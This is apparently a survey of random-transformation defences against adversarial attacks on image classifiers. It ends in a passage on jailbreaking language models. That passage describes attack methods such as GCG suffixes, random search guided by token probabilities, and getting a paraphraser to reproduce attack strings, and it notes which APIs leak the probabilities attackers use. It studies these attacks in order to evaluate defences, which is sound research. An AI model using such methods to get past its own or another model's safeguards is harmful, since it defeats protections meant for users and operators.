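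### The attack that broke it

Raff and colleagues tested the Barrage with a white-box attack, and the defence appeared far stronger than adversarial training. Some of the Barrage's operations have no usable gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate each one and computed the attack's gradients through these networks. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed that this approximation made the attack much too weak.

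Their attacker also had white-box access, including the network's weights and the exact gradients of any operations that have them. The original code and weights weren't public, so they rebuilt the defence. Most of their tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, or about 0.063.

The rebuilt Barrage classified 88.1% of pictures correctly without an attack. This fell to 52.3% when the attack used gradients from the imitation networks, and to 36.5% when it computed gradients as if the operations did nothing. It fell to 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients where available and imitations for the rest. One problem with the imitation networks was that each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, whereas a crop can move part of a picture much further.

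Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner then built the strongest random defence they could, with a pool of 33 operations and settings tuned by an automated search. They used only operations with exact gradients, so that if the attack did poorly, the cause would be the randomness and not missing gradients. The usual averaging attack computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. Their attack first averages the network's raw scores over the draws and then computes a margin from the average, which makes the gradient less erratic. It also gives more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections and uses momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

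| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Usual averaging attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, and the new loss and gradient weighting without momentum reduced it to 51%. The full attack kept improving for more than a thousand steps before levelling off.

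The break was less complete on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ∞ limit was 8/255. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts the Barrage among the few defences that still resist tailored attacks, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figure is reported fairly, but this view of the defence is generous, because an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 45.3% in the same comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues. That network used no random operations and was slightly more accurate on clean images.

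The paper's one small piece of score-based evidence comes from Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in the standard AutoAttack set. When a picture counted as fooled after a single misclassification, the three gradient-based attacks reduced Imagenette accuracy to 78.0%, and adding Square Attack lowered it only to 77.3%. But the gradient-based attacks also did badly despite having full access, and a better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The result is therefore better evidence of how AutoAttack's default settings perform than of how well the defence withstands a determined attacker with scores.

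### Many small steps already average

Averaging isn't always necessary to break a random defence. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), took white-box attacks that had defeated earlier defences with averaging and ran them again with only one random draw per step. Two of the five defences they tested are random input transformations in the sense used here:

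| Defence | With averaging: gradient computations | Success | One draw per step: gradient computations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo, Rana and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

They also tried random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack fooled the network on every picture, both with ten steps of five draws each and with fifty steps of one draw each.

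Fifty small steps with one random draw each work roughly as well as ten larger steps with five draws each, because the final change to the picture is the sum of all the steps. When the steps are small, the picture barely changes between them, so the true gradient stays almost the same while the random error varies. The useful parts of the steps therefore add up, and the errors partly cancel.

Suppose one colour value has a true slope of 1, and each draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. A single reading has the right sign only 63% of the time. An attacker who takes fifty equal steps, each following the sign of one reading, still moves that value in the right direction overall about 95% of the time. Averaging five readings before each of ten steps gives about the same result. This assumes that the slope doesn't change between steps, which is why the steps have to be small. For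 the random crops, Gao and colleagues cut the step size by a factor of 100.

Explicit averaging does help when the randomness is strong. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, far more than an operator would normally add, targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

### Robustness against invariance

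Adding more randomness to strengthen the defence makes the network misclassify ordinary pictures unless the operator trains it on transformed ones. That training teaches the network to be invariant, meaning it gives the same answer with or without the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that the training also removes the protection, because if the transformation made no difference to the network's output, attacking the defended network would be the same as attacking the undefended one.

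They illustrate the trade-off with inputs that are single numbers. Half belong to class +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and half belong to class −1 and follow one with mean −1, both with variance 1. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. An attacker may shift the input by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² before classification, which scatters the inputs and moves them to the right.

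With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct predictions that survive attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82% | 69% |
| Defence, no training | 71.1% | 86% | 61% |
| Defence, trained on transformed data | 76.0% | 84% | 64% |
| Trained defence with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82% | 69% |

Without training, the classifier keeps its boundary at zero, although the defence has moved the centre of class +1 to 2 and the centre of class −1 to 0. Inputs from class +1 now lie far from the boundary, so 93% of the correct predictions remain correct under attack. Half of class −1 is misclassified before any attack, and the third column excludes those errors. Training moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the centres, which recovers some accuracy but reduces the apparent robustness. A majority vote over many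 draws then removes the randomness and leaves the original classifier.

The last column multiplies clean accuracy by the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack, which gives the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack. By this measure, the defended classifiers do worse than the undefended one. The defence raises the survival rate only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs that would be easiest to attack.

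Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks. They applied up to six of the Barrage's operations to the inputs of an Imagenette network and ran the same white-box attack before and after training the network on transformed images. Training brought clean accuracy back above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Ali and colleagues, however, found that crops and rotations protected networks that largely tolerate them. On ImageNet, crop-resize lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised accuracy under attack by 17.7 points, which they cite as evidence that the trade-off strongly favours the defender. Both findings can hold, because a network's predicted class can stay the same while its scores vary. For example, a network may classify a picture as a cat at every angle while its margin varies between 0.35 and 0.45. That is invariant enough for the network's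 users, but the variation is large compared with how much a typical Square Attack query reduces the margin. Only a network with nearly constant scores would lose this protection.

The one-number example also leaves out the score-based attacker's main problem, which is finding a useful direction to move in. With one number, there are only two directions, and the right one is always towards the other class, so the attacker doesn't need to search. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, this search takes up most of the queries.

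### What the white-box results mean for an attacker with scores

The white-box attacks prove that some adversarial images within the perturbation budget fool the network at most angles, in most crops and under most sequences of operations. Any protection that random transformations give against a score-based attacker therefore comes from the difficulty of finding these images with a limited number of queries.

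Randomness that hardly slows a white-box attacker could still use up all of a score-based attacker's queries. One gradient computation on Inception v3 gives the slope for all 268,203 colour values in the image, so the 200 computations that defeated random resizing and padding supplied more than 50 million slopes. A score-based attacker with 10,000 queries gets only 10,000 margins, each from a different random transformation of the image.

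Small steps should help attacks that estimate gradients, as they help white-box attacks, because each query gets a new random transformation and the errors partly cancel over many steps. Random search benefits much less, because a single misleadingly low margin can still block later improvements. An attacker using Square Attack would probably have to average explicitly over the random transformations, as Ali and colleagues did.

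Gao and his co-authors accept that random transformations are useful against black-box attackers with few queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, they write that randomised defences "do make the attack harder in the black-box setting". They found no evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers.

Gao and colleagues add that an attacker might work out the transformations through queries and then average over them locally, unless the operator keeps changing the set. Without a copy of the network, though, the attacker can only transform pictures locally and still needs a query for each score. Knowing the transformations would help most if the attacker had a substitute network, because they could run the full averaging attack on it and then submit the result.

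Later researchers are also sceptical of randomness as a defence. Javeri and colleagues object that a determined attacker can average out the randomness or use more queries. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) argue in *Random Logit Scaling* that randomised defences often gain robustness by giving up accuracy. The first objection is sound in principle, but 100,000 queries per picture weren't enough to defeat crop-resize on nearly half of the ImageNet pictures that the network could classify. The second applies only weakly to mild crops and rotations with a vote, but much more to the Barrage. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive score-based attack on the full Barrage, so how well it would resist one is largely unknown.

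## Counting success against a randomised defence

If a defence adds fresh noise or takes a new crop for every query, the classifier may assign the same picture different classes on different queries. An altered picture then has some probability p of being misclassified, and an attack success rate means little unless the researcher explains how they convert p into a success or a failure.

### What counts as a success

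Under the simplest definition, the researcher submits the finished picture once and counts one wrong answer as a success. The expected success rate is then the average of p over all pictures. A researcher who requires a wrong answer in most draws counts only pictures with p above 50%. The loosest definition asks for at least one wrong answer in n tries, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A picture that fools the model 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of fooling it at least once in 20 tries. The chance is already above 50% after seven tries.

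*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses a much stricter rule, which requires ten wrong answers out of ten. The table compares this rule with the others.

| p | One draw | Most of many draws | At least once in 20 | Ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | No | 18% | About 0% |
| 10% | 10% | No | 88% | About 0% |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | Over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | Over 99.9% | 35% |

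The choice of definition makes no difference when an attack is strong enough. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a white-box attack on random resizing and padding met the ten-out-of-ten rule on every picture, even though it had to make the classifier assign each picture one particular wrong class. The definitions give different results when an attack works only some of the time, as most score-based attacks on randomised systems do.

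The right definition of success depends on what the attacker can do with a wrong answer from the model. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs only one success and can often try again. But if the operator closes the account after one refusal, the single-draw success rate is what matters. If the system checks the picture again every time somebody opens it, the attacker needs a picture that fools the model almost every time.

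Sharad and colleagues formalised the single-draw definition as a game. The attacker may query the classifier any number of times but may submit only one final candidate for each original picture, which the classifier then judges with fresh randomness. Misclassifications during the search do not count as successes.

An average success rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across pictures. Suppose one defence always fails on 10% of the altered pictures and never on the rest, while another fails 10% of the time on every picture. If the attacker submits each picture once, the expected success rate is 10% against either defence. With 20 tries per picture, the share that succeed at least once stays at 10% against the first defence but rises to 88% against the second.

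The same calculation applies to unattacked pictures. When Fu and colleagues added noise of 0.02 to the inputs of a WideResNet-50, the model misclassified 4.2% of the unattacked pictures it had classified correctly without noise. If every picture had the same 4.2% chance of an error on each try, 20 tries would produce at least one wrong answer for 58% of them. If the errors always fell on the same pictures, the figure would stay at 4.2%. A researcher who counts repeated tries should therefore also resubmit the unattacked pictures, or the count will include errors that the attack didn't cause.

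### The persistent attacker

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who sends the same picture repeatedly. They call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the predicted class and doesn't have to improve the picture between tries.

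If a randomised classifier gets a picture wrong with probability p on each try, it gets it right N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls as N grows unless p is zero. If the operator fixes the random numbers once and reuses them for every query, the average accuracy on a single try stays the same, but repeating a query always returns the same answer. The randomised version can therefore only do worse than the fixed one against repeated tries.

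They measured the effect on randomised smoothing, in which the operator adds noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through the classifier and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. For the fixed version, which they call Deterministic Smoothing, they used the same noise for every prediction. The randomised version was less robust at every vote size, including the 100 copies its designers used. Its accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more tries, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant.

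Lucas and colleagues then asked whether fixing the randomness makes a white-box attack easier. They compared random and fixed versions of three defences on CIFAR-10:

- Randomised smoothing was about equally robust in both versions once the vote included at least five copies.
- An energy-based defence, which adds noise and then nudges the picture towards what the model considers likely, gave nearly identical results with and without fresh noise.
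- DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when the operator alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern.

They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the voting, nudging or denoising, and that designers should avoid randomness where they can. The DiffPure result supports this only in part. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the noise stopped changing, so the changing noise had been obstructing the attack. An attacker could also cope with two known patterns by averaging over both, so the 83% probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separately evaluated DiffPure using exact gradients averaged over several draws, and measured its accuracy at 55.96% instead of the 70.64% originally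 claimed.

The advice to fix the randomness also applies less well to score-based attacks. Lucas and colleagues address white-box defences, and they accept that randomness makes query-based attacks harder. In the Square Attack tests by Ali and colleagues, a constant rotation or crop left the network less accurate than no transformation, while random ones helped. Fixing the randomness stops the persistent attacker but gives a score-based attacker consistent scores to search with.

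A fixed version of the defence is easier to check. Lucas and colleagues propose Subspace Grid-sweep, which searches a small slice of the space around a picture. The researcher picks one to six perpendicular directions, divides each into steps to form a grid, and classifies every grid point within the perturbation budget. With six directions and nine steps along each, this takes at most 531,441 queries. The researcher then runs a gradient attack in the same slice and compares the results. If the grid contains misclassified pictures that the gradient attack misses, the defence is probably making them harder for the attack to find rather than removing them.

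k-Winners-Take-All is a non-random defence that disrupts gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer. Against it, the grid found 95% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while projected gradient descent found 63% with one start and 91% with twenty. On an undefended network, projected gradient descent found 92% with one start and all of them with ten.

The grid needs only labels, so a researcher could also use it to check a score-based attack on a fixed transformation. But it covers only six of 3,072 directions, so an empty grid would be poor evidence that a picture is safe.

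### The lucky answer

Counting one wrong answer as a success can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The defence makes a new random draw for every candidate Square Attack submits, so a long search has many chances to get a wrong answer by accident. If that chance were 0.1% per query, a run of 1,000 queries would contain at least one accidental wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the attack stopped there, the image it had found would almost certainly fail when submitted again.

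If a picture fools the defence once but fails when rechecked, counting it as a success overstates the attack's strength, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because a sensible attacker would have noticed the failed recheck and kept searching with the remaining queries. The attack should therefore recheck each apparent success before it stops.

An attack could send each apparent success ten more times and stop only if at least six answers are wrong. A picture that fools the model 10% of the time would pass this test about once in 7,000 attempts, while one that fools it 80% of the time would pass 97% of the time. The extra queries are few compared with a budget of 10,000, though they should count towards it.

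Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, show how much an attack's measured success can depend on the counting method. They ran a white-box attack for 100 steps against a diffusion purifier (a defence that works like DiffPure), starting with 64 pictures that the system classified correctly, and classified every picture once after each step. The system's accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the run and was 21.9% at its worst step. Only 14.1% of the pictures, nine out of 64, were classified correctly after every step. The attack's success rate is therefore 72%, 78% or 86%, depending on which figure is used.

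The picture changed a little at every step, so the 86% is not quite a success rate for repeated tries on the same picture. It also doesn't measure how many of the other 55 pictures would fool the system on a fresh draw at the end. The 78% has a similar problem, because choosing the worst of 100 steps partly selects for unlucky draws.

Other researchers worry more about the opposite mistake, underestimating the risk. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) objects to classifying each adversarial picture only once, because an attacker can resubmit it, and its own attack evaluates pictures several times as it runs. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) makes the same criticism of earlier tests of diffusion purifiers and recommends that the operator take a majority vote over several purified copies.

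### Voting

A vote protects well against the persistent attacker when errors are rare. The table gives the chance of a wrong vote, assuming all wrong answers name the same class.

| Chance that one copy is misclassified | At least one wrong in 20 single draws | One vote of 5 copies | At least one wrong in 20 such votes | One vote of 101 copies | At least one wrong in 20 such votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
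| 10% | 88% | 0.9% | 16% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 32% | Over 99.9% | 2% | 34% |
| 45% | Over 99.9% | 41% | Over 99.9% | 16% | 97% |

Even a vote over 101 copies gives little protection when the chance of an error on each copy is close to one half. This probably explains why Lucas and colleagues still found a loss with votes over 100 copies. A score-based attacker is likely to produce pictures with error rates near one half, because the search pushes the margin towards zero and then past it.

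Voting also helps ordinary users. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers in front of an AI agent that answers questions about text in photographs. With one purifier, the agent lost 10.8 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked pictures when its score was averaged over four separate draws, but only 4.0 points when it took the most common answer from 20. Voting is slower, though, because 20 draws at 1.41 seconds each take about 28 seconds per picture if the operator runs them one after another.

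Returning scores averaged over 25 randomly transformed copies of an input has a drawback, because an attacker then gets as steady a score from one query as they would from averaging 25 single-copy queries.

The tests by Ali and colleagues suggest how much averaged scores could reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker averaged 50 draws at each of 10,000 steps, which took 500,000 queries per picture. If the system had returned scores averaged over 50 draws, the same search would have needed only 10,000. But voting still helped the defended networks in those tests. The operator loses little by averaging if the attacker is willing to send 500,000 queries, but averaging could let an attacker limited to 10,000 succeed where they would otherwise have failed.

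*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) provides related white-box evidence. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences they attacked, blends the input with 15 randomly chosen pictures and averages the network's outputs. Its designers had reported roughly 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran projected gradient descent through the whole defence and reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the network keeps without the defence. They didn't need to add any averaging, probably because the defence already averaged over 15 pictures.

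An operator who wants steady predictions without returning steady scores could use the vote only to choose the class and take the scores from a single draw. The class and the scores would sometimes disagree, which might confuse users. The operator could instead return each class's share of the vote. With ten copies, the shares change in steps of 0.1, which hides most small improvements, but an attacker could still follow larger ones. No study seems to have compared these options directly under a score-based attack with the same query budget.

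### A random draw fixed by the input

The operator can also compute the random numbers from the picture and a secret key. A different picture then gets a new draw, but the same picture always gets the same crop or noise and therefore the same scores, so an attacker gains nothing by resending an exact copy, whether to average the scores or to try again.

However, an attacker can easily make an almost exact copy. Changing one colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level out of 255 typically shifts the margin by about 0.00007G, where G is the length of the margin's gradient. Noise of strength 0.01 shifts it by about 0.01G, roughly 140 times as much. An attacker who sends 20 such copies gets 20 different noise draws for practically the same picture and can average the scores almost as well as before.

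Submitting near-copies should also restore the persistent attacker's chances. Sharad and colleagues note that changing a few pixels of a successful adversarial picture very probably produces another successful one, so their game gives credit for only one of them. They don't measure how often this happens. With an input-keyed defence, each near-copy would have its own chance p of success, so the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds would again be about 88% when p is 10%.

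The operator could compute the draw from a coarser version of the picture, so that near-copies share it. This creates a different problem. If x and x + μu receive the same noise νv, the attacker measures

f(x + μu + νv) − f(x + νv)

which is an exact difference for a slightly shifted picture. The noise no longer varies between the two answers, and the attacker can search much as if there were no defence, at least until a change is large enough to trigger a new draw. So a key that reacts to every pixel leaves averaging possible, and one that ignores small changes leaves small probes undisturbed. Nobody seems to have tested either version against a score-based attack.

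The key has to stay secret, or the attacker can work out each picture's draw in advance and look for favourable ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept such secrets if the operator can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them through queries. Fresh randomness passes this test, but a single random vector added to every output fails because the attacker can find it by subtraction. A secret key for choosing draws probably passes, though keeping it secret doesn't stop the attacker from submitting near-copies of a picture.

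If the input determines the random draw, users are also stuck with any wrong answer, because the same file gets the same result every time. With fresh randomness, they could submit the picture again and might get the right answer.

### Testing a randomised defence

A failed score-based attack on a randomised system is weak evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing gradient-free attacks failed most often because models were randomised, and that those attacks needed improvement. The designers of ME-Net, a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture, nevertheless reported that it withstood a score-based and a label-only attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do poorly against randomness. When they averaged a white-box attack over 40 random draws per step, ME-Net's accuracy fell from 35% to 15%.

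Carlini and colleagues recommend first running the attack with the randomness switched off. The researcher picks one crop or noise pattern and uses it for every query. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake or has poor settings, and its failure against the full defence isn't evidence that the defence works. Square Attack fools undefended networks on about 99% of images under common ℓ∞ budgets, so it should come close to that rate with mild fixed noise.

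*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a further check. The researcher replaces the network's last layer so that a known picture within the perturbation budget is certain to be adversarial, then checks whether the attack can find an adversarial picture. The researcher also tries about as many random pictures as the attack uses queries, to make sure the task isn't trivial. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the attack used in the original evaluation of a randomised defence passed this kind of test only 60% of the time. A new attack that averaged over the randomness then broke the defence.

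Once the attack works, the researcher turns the randomness back on gradually, for example from zero noise to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The success rate should begin to fall. At each level, the researcher should vary both the number of repeats and the size of the probes, since more repeats made some attacks on noise less effective and larger probes often helped without extra queries. Testing three probe sizes with three numbers of repeats gives nine attacks, and the best of them is the fairest measure of the defence.

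Tramèr and colleagues note that randomness makes it hard to tell which of several adversarial pictures is the strongest. Suppose an attacker has ten candidates that each fool the model 10% of the time, and checks each one once. There is a 65% chance that at least one will appear to succeed, although every candidate still has only a 10% chance on the next query. The researcher should choose a candidate with one set of random draws and measure its success rate with another. Lin and colleagues follow the second step by scoring their adaptive attacks on fresh noise. They also fix the voting rule beforehand on unattacked pictures.

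The last choice is the query budget, and two budgets are worth reporting. An equal budget, in which repeats count towards the usual 10,000 queries, shows how much averaging helps an attacker with limited queries. An enlarged budget of 100,000 lets the attacker test 10,000 candidates with ten repeats each. If the defence works against the equal budget but fails against the enlarged one, it mainly increases the number of queries the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises, and they consider more than 100,000 queries normal for a black-box attack.

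For each image, the researcher can report how many of, say, 100 fresh draws of the random transformation gave a wrong answer, both before and after the attack. Readers can use those counts to calculate the single-draw, majority or repeated-try success rate, whichever fits the system they want to protect.

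## Transformed prompts and images in language models

A chatbot answers in text instead of returning a score for each class, so an attacker needs another way to tell whether one altered input worked better than the last. The attacker's goals also differ. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model reads while working for someone else. For both, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful reply or action.

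Text attacks usually have no perturbation budget, because the altered prompt doesn't need to look ordinary. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes limiting how many times the attacker may run the model, which amounts to a query budget.

### What replaces the margin

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The attacker can choose a target reply, such as one that begins by agreeing to the request, and measure how likely the model is to give it. If the target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, each computed with the earlier ones in place, the probability of the whole target is their product, 0.04. Papers often convert this to perplexity, which is the probability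 raised to the power −1/n for a target of n tokens, and is lower when the target is more likely. In this example, the perplexity is about 2.9.

These probabilities change before the visible reply does. Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal 95% of the time and with the attacker's target 1% of the time. A new prompt that shifts these to 93% and 2% will still get a refusal on almost every try, but an attacker who sees the probabilities knows to keep it. RandomSearch, a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, makes random changes to a string at the end of the prompt and keeps those that make the target more likely, much like their earlier Square Attack.

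If the interface returns only text, the attacker can have another language model grade each reply, for example from 1 to 10. These grades are coarser than probabilities. They also vary, because the target model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the attacker may have to average several. But the attacker can also read in the reply why the model refused, which no score shows.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

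OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra, so these three can apparently still return token probabilities.

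OpenAI's reasoning models have withheld token probabilities since o1-preview, according to a user in the company's forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested later models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only the probability of the chosen token and gave server errors when users asked for more, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20 candidates. Even the single probability is useful to an attacker, because a fall in the probability of a refusal is a sign that the attack is progressing.

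The evidence for Google's models is older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface didn't support them. The exchange doesn't show whether Google's own interface returns them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but can also compute its gradients and so has white-box access.

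### SmoothLLM

Much of the early work on transforming prompts responded to GCG, a white-box attack from 2023. GCG adds a string of about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. It uses gradients to propose replacement tokens and the probability of the target reply to choose among them. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported that these strings are easily broken by small changes. In its tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but changing a tenth of the characters in the added string could bring the rate below 1%.

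SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt and randomly changes q per cent of the characters in each copy. It can insert extra characters, replace scattered ones ("swap") or replace a continuous stretch ("patch"). The model answers every copy, and a separate test labels each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of them; otherwise it returns a harmless answer. The changes cover the whole prompt because the operator doesn't know which part, if any, the attacker added.

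Robey and colleagues analyse the defence by assuming that an added string stops working once k of its characters have changed. Let α be the chance that a random copy has at least k changes in the string. The probability that the defence works is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The average Llama 2 prompt in their tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Suppose k is 5. With q = 5%, the defence replaces eight characters, of which four or five usually fall in the string. That makes α about 0.50, and a vote over ten copies succeeds 62% of the time. With q = 10%, it replaces 16 characters, α rises to about 0.99, and the vote almost never fails.

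The calculation holds for a given k, but the attacker influences k by choosing the prompt. A request in ordinary language can still work despite many misspellings, so its k may be far larger than that of a gibberish string. The results fit this explanation. With more than six copies and swaps, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate below 1% on both models and brought RandomSearch's close to zero. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, was harder to stop. SmoothLLM cut its success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

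Running the model N times for every request takes a lot of compute, but even two copies help. With q = 10% and swaps, two copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues note that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while the defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. But the attacker makes those queries only once per string, while the operator has to run the extra copies on every request from every user.

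The changed characters also make ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with q = 5% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that returns the answer to the unchanged prompt unless every copy produces a harmful answer. They report that it restores ordinary performance and is similarly robust. As described, however, the rule looks unsafe, because if an added string works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, the system would return the harmful answer. The version they tested may differ from the description.

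Attack success is harder to measure for a language model than for a classifier. With few copies of the prompt, changing them more heavily sometimes raised the measured attack success rate. The model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and the automatic test counted this as a jailbreak because it wasn't a standard refusal.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Random character changes have no usable gradient, so they built a substitute that applies the smoothing to tokens, ran GCG on it and transferred the resulting strings to SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ones made for an undefended model. This is weak evidence of security, because the attack never searched on SmoothLLM directly and still looked for brittle strings. An attacker could instead send fluent prompts to SmoothLLM and grade the replies. Repeated tries can also get a prompt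 past the vote, as they can with classifiers. If a prompt works on 30% of copies, it has about a 62% chance of passing at least one of 20 votes of ten copies each.

### Paraphrasing

An operator can also have a second language model reword the prompt. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of a benign request but lose the exact tokens that a GCG string depends on. Small changes to such a string often don't change the paraphrase, much as JPEG compression rounds away small changes to a picture. If the paraphraser picks its words partly at random, the attacker's feedback is also noisy.

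Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase prompts that contained GCG strings. The table shows how often each model then complied with a harmful request.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the attack. The small improvement on Alpaca came from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned its refusal instead.

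The defence lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. This was partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the user's question instead of rewording it, and the main model then received the answer as its prompt. The operator also has to run an extra model to reword each request, but only once, whereas SmoothLLM runs the main model N times.

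Jain and colleagues describe a two-stage adaptive attack. The attacker first finds a string that works on the main model, then finds a prompt that makes the paraphraser reproduce that string. With white-box access to a Llama 2 paraphraser, they showed that the second stage is possible by getting it to return all ten tokens of the string. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who can't see inside the paraphraser. They didn't report a success rate for the full attack.

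An attacker may find it simpler to write a fluent prompt whose persuasive content survives rewording than to get an adversarial string past the paraphraser. This is like using smooth patches against JPEG, and it doesn't require knowing which paraphraser the operator has chosen. Fluency isn't always enough, though. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) tested an attack called ObscurePrompt, which easily passed a filter for gibberish. Paraphrasing still cut its success rate on Llama2-70b from 75.3% to 24.4% and lowered the rate on every other model tested, probably because the attack relies on obscure wording and paraphrasing makes the request clearer. The attack wasn't adapted to paraphrasing.

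*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's random character changes with several rewrites that keep the meaning, and trains a small network to choose the type of rewrite. In tests with three models and three attacks, it reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than earlier defences. Paraphrasing remains a common baseline. *MemPoison* (2026), for instance, tests paraphrasing by several models against attacks that plant false entries in AI agents' long-term memory.

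### Retokenisation

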